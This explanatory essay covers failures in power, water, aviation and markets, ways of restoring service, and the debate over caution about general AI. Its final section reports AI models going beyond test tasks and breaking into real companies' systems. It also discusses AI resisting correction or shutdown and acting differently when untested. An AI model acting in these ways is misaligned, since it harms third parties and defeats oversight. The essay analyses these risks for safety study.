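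Some failures happen too fast even for an agent that needs no approval. The Iberian blackout left 24 seconds to respond, so the agent that takes 45 seconds would not have finished in time.

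## Stopping the spread and restoring service

Even if nobody can find a fault in time, operators can limit how far it spreads and how long people go without the service. For many services, a four-day outage is about four times as bad as a one-day outage. For power or water, it is much more than four times as bad, because homes, hospitals and shops depend on reserves that run out.

### How harm grows with time

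*What happens during a blackout*, a 2011 report for the German parliament by Petermann, Bradke and colleagues, examines a hypothetical power cut that covers several German states and lasts at least two weeks.

| Service | Expected course |
|---|---|
| Telephones | Fixed lines fail at once; mobile masts soon overload or run out of backup power |
| Transport | Electric trains stop at once; car traffic falls sharply after a day because petrol stations cannot pump |
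| Water | Most storage and backup power lasts a few hours at most; high ground gets no water |
| Hospitals | Reduced service on generators after a day; care close to collapse within a week |
| Food | Shelves empty within days; few warehouses have backup power for more than two days |

Payments between banks would mostly continue during a power cut, but a shop without electricity cannot take card payments. A gas boiler needs electricity for its pump and controls, so a house may become dangerously cold in January, though losing heating would matter little in June.

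These failures would also make each other worse. Nursing homes and dialysis centres would send patients to hospitals whose own supplies were running down, and tankers would struggle to reach the hospitals with diesel for their generators. This scenario is hypothetical, and Petermann and colleagues acknowledged many uncertainties, particularly about backup power for telephones.

The harm from an outage can grow faster than its length because more services exhaust their reserves as it continues. Suppose a town has three services with reserves of 4, 24 and 72 hours, and each does one unit of harm for every hour after its reserve runs out. A 12-hour outage then does 8 units of harm, a 24-hour outage 20, a 48-hour outage 68 and a 96-hour outage 188. The longest outage lasts eight times as long as the shortest but does more than 23 times as much harm. Restoring service after two days instead of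 four would prevent almost two thirds of the harm.

### Deaths during power cuts

Officials attributed eight deaths to the Iberian blackout, half of them from fires or carbon monoxide, but the true number was probably much higher. Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, trained three statistical models on daily deaths in 22 regions from 2010 to 2024, allowing for temperature, season, public holidays and the pandemic. They used the most accurate one to predict how many people would have died that week without a blackout.

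In Spain, 167 more people died than predicted (95% credible interval 28 to 300) on the day of the blackout and the next two days, an increase of 2.4%. Nearly all the extra deaths came on the two days after the blackout, and 98 were among women over 84. An earlier Spanish study, *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, estimated a similar total of 147 from the country's routine monitoring of deaths.

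Portugal had no clear increase in deaths, and Spain's estimate for the whole week is only 72 excess deaths, with an interval that includes zero. Konstantinoudis and Riou suggest that some very frail people died a few days earlier than they otherwise would have. Counting the whole week also adds random variation, which makes a small effect harder to detect.

The blackout of August 2003 had a larger effect on New York City, where Anderson and Bell (2012) estimated about 90 excess deaths, with deaths from disease up 25% and accidental deaths up 122%. *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* lists stopped lifts, slower ambulances and closed pharmacies as possible reasons. Spain's blackout came in mild spring weather, which may explain part of the difference.

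Deaths from a power cut are harder to measure when a storm caused it, because the storm kills people too. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations Among Florida Nursing Home* (Skarha, Gordon and colleagues, 2021) dealt with this by comparing nursing homes that had all been through Hurricane Irma in 2017. Of 591 homes, 299 lost power. Their residents had 25% higher odds of dying within a week than residents of the other homes, and 12% higher odds within 30 days. The researchers did not know how long most of the power cuts lasted, so they could not test whether longer ones killed more people.

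After Hurricane Maria, crews in Puerto Rico needed more than 200 days to restore electricity to most residents, though many got it back sooner, and only 9 of 68 hospitals had their supply back after a month, according to *Changes in Migration and Mortality Among Patients With Kidney Failure*. *Hurricane María and Public Health in Puerto Rico* reports that one children's hospital ran out of diesel for its generators several times a week.

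Cowan, Zavala and colleagues (2025), in *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria*, counted 1,650 more deaths in the six months after the storm than in the same period a year earlier. This understates the excess, because many people had left Puerto Rico. The earlier period had 16,860 deaths, but at the same death rate the smaller population would have had about 16,300, which raises the excess to roughly 2,200. Other estimates reach 3,500. None of these figures separates deaths caused by the power cut from those caused by flooding, damaged roads and lost homes.

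### Restarting a dead grid

Most power stations need electricity from the grid to start, because it runs their pumps, fans and controls. After a total blackout, operators begin with the few stations that can start without grid power, a procedure called a *black start*. A hydroelectric plant needs only a battery or a small diesel engine to open its water gates and energise its generator, as CleanTechnica's *From Darkness to Light* (2025) explains. Some gas turbines can start with batteries or compressed air.

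The operators then send power along a line to a second station so that it can start its own pumps. They alternate between connecting customers and adding generation, keeping supply and demand in balance at every step. Balancing them is delicate because the restored area is small. Connecting a district that uses 20 megawatts changes demand by less than a thousandth on a grid the size of Spain's, but by a fifth on an island of 100 megawatts. Before closing the switch that joins two islands, operators have to match their voltage, their frequency and the timing of their alternating current.

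Several black-start attempts failed in Spain. Crews tried to build up islands of restored power in Galicia, Cantabria, Andalusia and other regions, but eventually had to bring in power from neighbouring zones, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Some black-start units did not start, and solar panels that the operators could not control made the islands unstable. Even so, Portugal's grid was fully back by 12:22 a.m. and Spain's main grid by about 4 a.m. It helped that France and Morocco still had electricity and could supply some. If the blackout had spread across Europe, Spain would have had to rely much more on its own black starts.

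Restarting a grid also takes many telephone calls, and telephone networks need power. In April 2025 the national grid operators' voice lines kept working, but those of some local distribution companies and power stations failed. If the backup batteries at telephone exchanges last eight hours, crews have to restore power to the exchanges by then or finish the restart without telephones. The European panel recommended that grid operators and important power stations have at least 24 hours of voice communication that does not depend on public networks. Even that would have been far too little in Puerto Rico, where the hurricane disabled 85% of the mobile phone masts.

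### Switching to manual control

Switching off a misbehaving AI controller helps only if people or simpler equipment can do its work fast enough. Britain's air traffic control lacked an adequate substitute on 28 August 2023, when a system that did not use AI failed. Its flight-planning software received a route in which two points had the same name, could not interpret it, and shut down rather than pass on unsafe data. The backup ran the same software, received the same route and shut down too, all within about 20 seconds. Staff could enter perhaps 60 flight plans an hour by hand, compared with several hundred normally, and the disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers.

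Shutting down was arguably the right response to data the software could not interpret, and nobody was hurt. But people could do only a fraction of the work, because the service had grown to a size that only software could handle. A company that uses AI to double the number of deliveries or patients it can manage should expect the same problem, even if its staff still know how to do the job.

A fallback worked much better in Ukraine. On 23 December 2015, attackers took control of computers at three regional electricity distribution companies, using passwords stolen months earlier. Operators watched the cursor move across their screens as the attackers opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations. About 225,000 customers lost power. The attackers also erased files, disabled the devices that passed remote commands to substations, and flooded a call centre with calls so that customers could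 not report the outage. The attack involved no AI. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over it.

Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, and customers had power again within about six hours. The companies did not need to repair their computers first or find out how the attackers had got in. More than two months later, the control centres were not fully working, and staff were still operating breakers by hand.

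The crews could do this because the breakers had manual controls, the companies had people who knew how to use them, and there were few enough sites to reach in an evening. The high-voltage grid was also still running, so nobody had to attempt a black start. The journalist Kim Zetter, who reconstructed the attack for Wired in 2016, noted that many American control systems had no manual backup. Power was easier to restore in Ukraine partly because the companies there had automated less.

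### Whether people keep the skill

Bainbridge predicted in 1983 that operators would lose skills they no longer used, and there is now some direct evidence of this with AI. In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced an AI tool for spotting polyps. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the tool was introduced, and in 22.4% of patients in the three months after.

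That is a large drop in a short time, and these were experienced doctors. But the study was observational and had no comparison group of centres without AI. The patients or the workload may also have changed, so the tool may not have caused the whole drop.

Shen and Tamkin, researchers associated with Anthropic, ran a randomised experiment in early 2026 with 52 programmers who were learning an unfamiliar software library. Those who could use an AI assistant scored about 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those who worked without one. The experiment studied learning a skill rather than losing one, but operators also have to replace staff who retire. If new staff learn the job with AI from their first day, there may eventually be nobody who has done it without AI.

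A 2014 experiment suggests which skills disappear first. Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with various kinds of automation switched off. The pilots could still read their instruments and handle the aircraft fairly well, but they had more trouble keeping track of where they were, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. A power company could miss the same weakness in its staff if it tests only whether they can close a breaker by hand, and not whether they know which one to close.

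None of these studies tested operators of power grids or waterworks. Regular practice is the obvious remedy, but a company that runs a service without AI for one day a month loses the AI's benefit on about 3% of days, and customers may get worse service on those days. Training in a simulator avoids this, but the simulator needs to include the failures that staff will actually face.

### Spare capacity and separate networks

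Restoring service is much easier if the failure has not spread far. *Spare capacity* limits the spread because working parts can take on extra load without reaching their limits. The European panel simulated the Iberian blackout and found that larger reserves of equipment for absorbing reactive power could have prevented the cascade. This is good evidence because the panel modelled a real event in detail, although a simulation can leave things out.

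Spare capacity means paying for equipment that sits idle most of the time. After Hurricane Irma, 12 residents died at a nursing home that had lost its air conditioning. Florida then required nursing homes to have backup power and enough fuel for 96 hours of cooling. Skarha and colleagues cite an early official estimate that this would cost about $121 million over five years, or roughly $180,000 for each of the state's nearly 700 homes. Spare capacity also has to work when it is needed. In November 2026, Microsoft nominally had enough, but a latent fault had made part of it useless.

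Separation limits how far a disturbance can travel. Quebec's grid joins its neighbours through direct-current links, which do not pass on swings in frequency, and it kept its power in August 2003 when neighbouring Ontario lost power. But separation also limits how much electricity a grid can import in an emergency. Texas runs its own grid with only small links to other states, so it could import little electricity in February 2021, when extreme cold shut down many of its power stations. More than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power. The state attributed 246 deaths to the storm, most of them from hypothermia.

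An operator can send readings from a control network to an AI system without giving that system any way to send commands back. The AI can then give advice but cannot operate a valve, even to close one in an emergency.

### Automatic disconnection and trading halts

Grid operators often save most of a network by disconnecting part of it. In Texas in 2021, the grid's frequency stayed below a critical level for 4 minutes and 23 seconds. After nine minutes below that level, many of the remaining power stations would have disconnected to avoid damage, and the whole grid could have collapsed. Control-room staff prevented this by ordering local companies to cut off customers, many of whom had no heating for days.

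In the Iberian blackout, automatic disconnection at the border spared the rest of Europe, but the automatic defence plans inside Spain and Portugal made the failure worse. They cut off customers who had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected, according to a presentation published by Cambridge Judge Business School (2026). Power Magazine reports that such schemes often disconnect rooftop solar panels along with the homes, which removes generation when the grid most needs it.

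Half an hour earlier, the operators had set the direct-current link to France to a constant flow to calm the oscillations (Bialek, 2026, *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*). When Spanish generators began to disconnect, the link therefore kept exporting electricity that Spain needed. It was the last connection to fail, three seconds after the ordinary lines.

Stock exchanges use *trading halts* in a similar way. For most of the trading day, American exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls by 7%, and again if it falls by 13%. A fall of 20% at any time closes the market until the next day. A halt gives people time to find out what has happened and enter new orders, but even people who urgently need cash cannot sell until it ends. Prices began to recover straight after the five-second pause in the flash crash of 2010, which is good evidence that a halt can work. The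 four market-wide halts of March 2020 are harder to judge because nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without them.

Trading halts can backfire, as they did in China in January 2016. Its exchanges had introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On the fourth trading day, prices fell 5% within a quarter of an hour. Because the second limit was so close to the first, investors hurried to sell when trading resumed, before they could be trapped, and the market closed almost at once. Regulators suspended the rule that night.

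### Staged updates and different suppliers

In a *staged update*, a company installs new software on a small share of machines and waits before updating the rest. This would almost certainly have limited the CrowdStrike outage, because the faulty file crashed computers as soon as they loaded it. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of the 8.5 million machines that crashed, only 85,000 would have needed repair.

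Installing an update in stages is a poor way to catch a latent fault. Microsoft installed its July fix gradually, yet the fault stayed hidden for more than three months. Suppose a fault appears on average once in 10,000 days of use on one machine. A one-day trial on 100 machines has a 1% chance of revealing it, while a one-month trial on 1,000 machines has a 95% chance. But a month is a long time to leave a security flaw open when attackers already know about it, and the pressure to patch quickly in 2026 made long trials harder to justify.

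Buying from *different suppliers* protects against a flaw that only one of them has. Airbus has long used flight-control computers with different processors and separately written software, so that one programming mistake is less likely to disable all of them. The British flight-planning system had no such difference when it failed. A second, separately written program might have rejected the confusing route and carried on. But the operator has to buy, test and update two systems and train staff on both. The experiments with programs that vote suggest that using different systems helps, but less than it would if their failures were independent.

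### Protective devices that do not use AI

A simple device, such as a lock on a hospital's last open valve, can also sit between a controller and the equipment and block dangerous commands. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) points to guidance from the international standards body ISO on putting safety functions that do not use AI around equipment that AI controls. The designer of such a device needs to know only which states of the equipment are unsafe, not how the AI works.

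Some of the best evidence for independent protection comes from the Therac-25, a 1980s radiation therapy machine that did not use AI. It relied on software for protections that earlier models had also built into their hardware. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, and several of them died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who investigated the accidents, reported that an older model, the Therac-20, contained one of the same software errors. There, the error only blew fuses, because separate circuits stopped the beam. The comparison is close to a natural experiment because the machines shared an error but only the Therac-20 had independent protection against it.

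Protective devices can also act when they should not. In Spain, some generators disconnected at voltages they should have tolerated, and some disconnected without the short delay that would have let a brief spike pass. Each device protected its own plant but made the blackout more likely. Protective devices are also limited to blocking what their designers can define in advance. Designers can easily specify that a hospital's last open valve must never close, but it is much harder to specify which of a thousand delivery schedules will leave a town short of food.

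### The rules on AI in infrastructure

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, classes AI as "high-risk" when it serves as a safety component in managing road traffic, important digital infrastructure, or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. Suppliers have to assess the risks, document the system, keep it robust and monitor it after sale. As Sharma and Pursiainen note, the Act does not prohibit fully automatic operation, but people must be able to oversee the system and, where appropriate, it must have built-in limits that it cannot override. There must also be a way to stop the system safely, and it must automatically record its operation. Operators have to keep these records for at least six months.

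These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the Parliament and the member states backed 2 December 2027 as the new date for these infrastructure systems. For AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, the new date is 2 August 2028. Systems already in use when the duties begin are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly. It may be hard to tell whether a supplier's overnight model update counts as such a change.

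The Act has other gaps. Its infrastructure list omits payments and food distribution, although EU banks have had to follow a separate law on digital resilience since January 2025. The Act's introduction describes safety components as parts the infrastructure can function without, such as a water pressure monitor. That leaves some doubt about whether an AI that runs the pumps every day counts as one, even though its failure could do more harm. Companies must report a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, but most blackouts, including those that kill people, are reversible.

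The main official guidance in the United States on AI in industrial control is a set of voluntary principles that CISA and its partners published in December 2025. They advise operators to understand the particular risks of AI, consider whether they need it, test it, assign responsibility for it, and build in human oversight and ways to fail safely. They also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills they need when it stops working.

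Sharma and Pursiainen propose matching the degree of oversight to the task. AI could balance a grid within milliseconds without approval, because people are too slow, and could run steady operations under supervision. A person would have to approve each important step in restoring service, and in a crisis people would set the goals and limits. This seems sensible, but the operator would have to switch from supervising to deciding just as the situation became confusing, the handover that Bainbridge considered so difficult.

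### Whether safeguards can be enough

Perrow doubted that any collection of safeguards could make a complex, tightly coupled system safe. In the 1980s, researchers including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick began to study organisations that seemed to prove him wrong, such as American aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres. These *high-reliability organisations* did dangerous work every day with very few accidents.

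The researchers found that people in these organisations followed rank in quiet periods, but when the pace rose, whoever knew most about the problem made the decisions. Even a junior sailor could stop a landing. Staff trained constantly, reported their own mistakes and treated small oddities as possible signs of something worse. Gazos and colleagues explain that this answers Perrow's claim that an organisation cannot be centralised and decentralised at once. People close to the equipment can spot trouble and react, while the centre coordinates the wider response.

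The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). No weapon had ever exploded by accident, which seemed to favour the high-reliability school. But Sagan found a long series of near misses in the records, and safeguards had contributed to some of them. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder and set off the sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, the wrong alarm rang and sent crews running to nuclear-armed aircraft before an officer stopped them on the runway.

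That night, the alarm system nearly caused a disaster through an interaction nobody had foreseen, as Perrow would expect, and an alert person caught the mistake, as Weick would expect. Even a perfect record would not show which view is right, because an organisation that has gone 30 years without a catastrophe can be 95% confident only that its rate is below about one catastrophe every ten years. Sagan also argued that organisations learn less from near misses than the high-reliability school hoped, because people who fear blame hide or reinterpret what happened.

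Safeguards can create new risks because they add parts, and parts can interact. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) notes that some measures for managing AI risk are themselves sources of risk. At the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan in 1966, a metal plate that engineers had added as a safety feature came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the fuel melted. Adding 50 safeguards to a plant with 1,000 parts increases the number of parts by 5% and the number of possible pairs of failures by about 10%, or 51,225. Nearly all of those pairs are harmless, and the safeguards may prevent far more accidents than they cause, but the number of safeguards is a poor measure of safety.

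In a 2009 paper with Nicolas Dulac, Karen Marais and John Carroll, Leveson argued that both schools confused safety with reliability. A system can be unsafe even if every part works as specified. The Mars Polar Lander was probably lost in 1999 because its software registered a jolt from the unfolding legs as a touchdown and shut off the engines. The legs and the software had both behaved as specified, so more reliable parts or spare copies would not have helped.

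She also doubted that the high-reliability studies had tested Perrow's theory fairly. An aircraft carrier has more slack than it seems to, because a pilot who cannot land can usually fly round and try again. But she thought Perrow was too pessimistic, because engineers can remove a hazard or simplify a design instead of adding another backup. Her own method treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts identify which limits the system must stay within, who or what enforces each one, and whether that person or machine has accurate information about what is happening.

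Leveson's method fits the Iberian blackout well. The voltage had to stay within limits, but nobody enforced them reliably, and conventional power stations faced no penalty for giving too little voltage support. The panel told regulators to check that companies follow the rules, as well as to write them. But the method depends on somebody thinking of the right limits in advance, which is harder than listing the missing controls after an accident.

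AI fits awkwardly into the high-reliability approach, which relies on people improvising. Gazos and colleagues argue that an AI controller cannot pass authority to someone better qualified unless its designers provided for this, and cannot invent a truly new response because it depends on past data. They were writing about narrow tools, whereas a general model can suggest a step that nobody has tried. That would help if the suggestion were good, but could be dangerous if nobody had time to check it.

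*Machine Failing*, a study of software in military accidents, argues that both schools also start too late, after an organisation has begun to use a system. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. The system's clock had lost precision because the computer had been running for so long. Specialists knew about the error and had written a fix, but gave it low priority because they did not expect soldiers to run the computer for long periods without restarting it. The soldiers could not have corrected the error by being more alert, and the failure was not a system accident in Perrow's sense either, because the error was well understood. A water company that rents an AI model may be in the same position if the developers have never seen how the company's staff use it at night.

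## The argument from network failures to caution about general AI

Some researchers argue that general AI needs stricter treatment than earlier technologies received, because people could not learn from its failures in the usual way. The argument has four steps.

1. Societies have made dangerous technologies safe largely by learning from accidents.
2. People can learn from an accident only if enough of society is still working afterwards to respond, and if somebody can find the cause before the same thing happens again.
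3. A failure of general AI that spreads through infrastructure might meet neither condition.
4. Developers and operators should therefore show that such a system is safe before they deploy it widely.

The fourth step does not follow from the other three alone. It also assumes that someone can show safety in advance, and that waiting does less harm than the failures it prevents would. Critics dispute both assumptions as well as the numbered steps.

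| Mechanism | Step it supports | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Reforms after Three Mile Island | 1 | A whole industry learned from one plant's accident |
| Poor instruments and silent alarms | 2 | People found the cause too late to act on it |
| Cascades between networks | 3 (survival) | The failure reaches those who would have helped |
| Flaws shared by copies | 3 (survival) | Distant sites fail at once, and barriers between them do not help |
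| Loss of manual skill | 3 (survival) | Fewer people can run the service without AI |
| Opaque models | 3 (diagnosis) | Engineers can find the faulty part and still not know which other copies are safe |

The published explanations do not list AI as a cause of any of the infrastructure failures behind the first four rows. The evidence on skill comes from doctors, pilots and programmers, and the evidence on opacity comes from studies of models outside control rooms. Nobody has documented a failure that combines all of these mechanisms, so step 3 is a prediction about what would happen if they occurred together.

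### How the argument developed

The mathematician Norbert Wiener made an early version of this argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, 1960). Programs had begun to learn games such as checkers well enough to beat the people who wrote them. Wiener accepted that people might eventually understand anything such a machine did, but thought they might understand it too late, like a driver who reacts after the car has hit the wall. He imagined that a machine trained on war games whose rules did not match what the country wanted might win on points while sacrificing the nation. He concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure of its purpose beforehand. His argument depends on the machine's speed and applies even if the machine is not connected to a network.

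In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that trial and error cannot work for events that would destroy intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. Humanity formed its attitudes to risk by managing disasters that recur and leave survivors, such as plagues, and he called even the worst of these "mere ripples" in the long history of the species. There is no second attempt after an existential catastrophe, so foresight has to replace experience. A month-long blackout across a continent would also be a ripple by this standard, so anyone who applies Bostrom's reasoning to infrastructure has to show separately that the damage could be permanent.

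Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, brought the argument closer to infrastructure in a 2018 paper on "normal AI accidents". He applied Perrow's theory to narrow AI, which often runs in networked, opaque systems under competitive pressure. He argued that failures in these systems could spread quickly and that people might struggle to detect or contain them in time. Bianchi and colleagues cite him as saying that a company racing its competitors is more likely to neglect testing. Maas thought large cascading errors were inevitable, but he used the theory to recommend safer ways to deploy AI and did not call for a halt.

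In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a *correlated automation failure*. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack pushes a few automated systems into conditions unlike those in their training. Their failures make conditions stranger for other systems, and more of them fail. If society depends on automation for nearly everything, it may be unable to recover. Christiano expected people to understand this danger in general terms but to put off expensive remedies until they had a clear warning. He added that if they were good at fixing small failures, they might never see a medium-sized failure that could serve as that warning.

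*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, comes closest to stating step 4. It treats accidents inside organisations as one of four sources of catastrophe, alongside malicious use, competitive races and AI systems that escape control. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside noted that people can take years to discover a technology's dangers, so companies should present positive evidence of safety before going ahead. They also recommended restricting AI in critical infrastructure.

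In their 2025 complexity-theory paper, Kolt and colleagues argue that the case for intervention can weaken as knowledge improves. Closing a border early in a pandemic, when officials still know little about the disease, may stop it. By the time they know more, the disease may have spread too far for closure to help. The same could happen with a flaw in a widely used trading program. A regulator would then have to reach every organisation that uses the program, and probably could not do so through manual inspection. Kolt and colleagues also criticise the European Union's AI Act for defining systemic risk partly by what is "reasonably foreseeable", since people rarely foresee cascades. They only partly acknowledge a drawback of acting early, which is that officials with little information will sometimes close a border against a disease that was never going to spread.

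### What generality adds

Maas's version of the argument already covers narrow tools, so singling out general AI requires a further reason. Williams and Yampolskiy quote an earlier claim that safety failures in narrow AI matter about as much as ordinary cybersecurity failures, but that the problem is "fundamentally different" for general AI.

A networked failure differs from a local accident partly because it can reach further. If many organisations rent the same general model, a flaw in it can disable a service and those who would have helped at the same time. The AI that investigates the failure may be another copy of that model. Bianchi and colleagues add *availability* to Perrow's two properties for a related reason. Anyone can download a model, whereas few people can build a reactor, so the places where something can go wrong are scattered across the world.

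A general model can also take actions that nobody specified. The valve controller at the pumping station could do harm only by opening or closing valves, but an agent with general software tools could do harm in many more ways. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, researchers asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with its internet access left on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

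Four other incidents show how long such actions can go unnoticed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, found three of the incidents but missed a batch of records containing the fourth, which dated from January and was discovered in August. The company then searched about 481 million records, looked more closely at 9.2 million, and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic had detailed records of its own models, but a water company that rents a model might have far fewer. The rates of such incidents in these tests are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the testers had asked the models to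 hack.

General AI might also have a goal of its own. Unlike a stuck valve, which does not resist repair, such a system may treat correction or shutdown as an obstacle, because it cannot reach its goal once somebody has changed it or switched it off. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, stress that this behavior requires neither consciousness nor hostility, and that a capable system need not behave this way.

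Testing could not expose a model that misbehaves only when it judges that nobody is testing it. Every test would produce the same record as a test of a sound model, so the fault would not be diagnosable through any number of tests. An engineer could find it only by looking inside the model or watching it in real use. The evidence for such behaviour is still limited. Researchers have planted faults that survived safety training, but Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four break-ins. It concluded that the models had dismissed signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their task recklessly. The break-ins are evidence that models take actions nobody specified, but only weak evidence that they have an aim that would resist repair.

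Dependence on a system can have much the same effect even if the system has no aim. Sienicki and Sienicki note that an organisation may have the legal right and the physical means to switch a system off, yet keep it running because essential services would stop without it. Shutting down a model also does not undo changes it has already sent out, such as faulty settings written to 500 substations the week before.

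### Learning without accidents

Aviation is the standard example for step 1. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated in 2024 that the worldwide risk of death per passenger boarding fell from about 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Better engines and radar contributed, as did a long practice of investigating each crash and changing aircraft and training to prevent another.

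But people can also prepare for failures they have not yet experienced. Programmers fixed the year 2000 date fault before it could do much damage. Williams and Yampolskiy note that high-reliability organisations rely on only a limited amount of trial and error. An aircraft carrier's crew, for example, learns to fight deck fires before one breaks out. If general AI allows the same kind of preparation, the lack of survivable accidents matters less.

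The date fault was unusually easy to prepare for, though, because everyone knew what it was, when it would occur and roughly what to search for. Learning in advance works well for known dangers, but step 3 is mostly about unknown dangers, which accidents reveal.

Survivable accidents do not guarantee learning either. In 2009, a misconfigured router delayed hundreds of flights. Engineers understood why, yet in 2026 the same kind of work on the same network halted flights across the country. Williams and Yampolskiy describe a general process called *practical drift* that may explain part of this pattern. During quiet years, staff find shortcuts that save time and do no visible harm, and everyday practice moves away from the written procedure. When an emergency then requires everyone to coordinate closely, they no longer follow the procedure they need. Step 1 therefore somewhat overstates how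 well societies learn from accidents, which weakens the argument's account of the past but gives no reason to think AI is safer.

AI has begun to produce accidents that people can survive and study. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that after the break-ins and similar incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety. This looks like ordinary learning, and it counts against the idea that the first serious failure of general AI must be the last.

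Such learning helps most when small and large failures have the same causes, because fixing the small ones then makes the large ones rarer. But if a large failure comes from a shared flaw that only unusual conditions reveal, a company can fix small failures for years without fixing that flaw. In Microsoft's November 2026 outage, for example, automatic repairs to individual servers hid the flaw from customers for hours before it disabled most of the gateway. The lack of warning that Christiano describes arises in the same way, although he was writing about whole societies.

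### Recovery and gradual adoption

Every network failure described so far ended in recovery. Spain had power again within a day, the airlines recovered from CrowdStrike's faulty file, and even Puerto Rico eventually rebuilt its grid. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, use considerations of this kind to argue against drastic measures on AI in general. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect AI to change society over decades, because organisations need time to reorganise their work, and to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They doubt that a company would trust a system with important decisions before it had proved reliable in lesser roles. They recommend resilience, the ability to absorb damage and recover from it, over attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands.

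A software failure usually leaves the pipes, cables and generators intact, so people can restart the service once they disconnect the faulty system. Operators have also been cautious so far, and AI still seems rare in the live control of grids and waterworks.

Past recoveries are weaker evidence than their number suggests. If 50 large network failures had all ended in recovery, someone who knew nothing else could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 6% of such failures are unrecoverable. More importantly, each recovery relied on something outside the failure. Spain drew power from France and Morocco, Ukrainian crews closed breakers by hand, and the FAA went back to 25-year-old routers. Wide adoption of one general model could remove such reserves, because people dislike paying for old equipment and idle skills. A country can keep these reserves on purpose, but doing so is itself a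 form of caution, and the remaining disagreement is over whether companies will pay for them unless required to.

AI adoption is also less gradual than the slow pace of official approval suggests. A power company may spend five years deciding whether AI should control its grid. Meanwhile, its suppliers can use AI to write the software it already runs, and its staff can rush to install fixes for flaws that AI has found, even though nobody at the company decided to adopt AI. Even a slow introduction reveals a problem early only if the risk grows roughly in step with use. In the interdependent networks that Buldyrev and colleagues modelled, losses grew modestly up to a threshold and then became total.

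Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that resilience would handle most failures. Whether it would handle the worst one depends on how much of the backup equipment shares the fault. Sienicki and Sienicki make a similar point about the history of aviation, medicine and nuclear power, which shows that institutions can adapt to a new danger but not that they will adapt in time.

### From a wide outage to a permanent catastrophe

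Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish blackouts from the end of civilisation, though people who discuss AI risk often move quickly from one to the other. They count three outcomes as permanent: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, and a lasting loss of human influence over the future. A wide outage is none of these, and a disaster is not permanent merely because people have not recovered by some date.

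Let *C* be a disaster on the scale of civilisation that AI helps to cause, and let *E* be any of the three permanent outcomes. *Q* is the chance that humanity avoids all three once *C* has happened. Then

P(*E*) = P(*C*) × (1 − *Q*) + P(*E* without *C*).

Suppose the chance of such a disaster this century is 10%, and humanity would avoid a permanent outcome in 99 out of 100 cases. The first term is then 0.1%. These numbers are invented, and Sienicki and Sienicki offer no estimates. A common mistake is to multiply the 10% by the value of humanity's whole future. This combines the probability of the disaster with the harm of a permanent outcome, and overstates this part of the risk a hundredfold.

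The chance of avoiding a permanent outcome can also mislead people who use it to judge a safety measure. Suppose new safeguards mainly prevent the milder disasters, so that P(*C*) falls from 10% to 2% and the first term from 0.1% to 0.05%. *Q* then drops from 99% to 97.5% because the remaining disasters are harder to recover from on average, even though the total risk of a permanent outcome from disasters has halved.

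Evidence from infrastructure bears mostly on P(*C*), and only indirectly. Anyone who argues that a long failure of power and water would be permanent has to explain why the survivors could not grow food, relearn how to run the equipment and rebuild. Puerto Rico's recovery cannot settle this, because help came from places that still had electricity, and a worldwide failure would leave no such places. Recovery would then be slower and more deadly, but still far from impossible.

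The second term does not require a disaster. People might delegate one function after another to AI until nobody could run the economy without it or change what it did. Learning from accidents would offer little protection, because there might be no accident to learn from. Sienicki and Sienicki treat this as a possibility that needs its own evidence. Past outages provide little of that evidence, except about fading manual skills.

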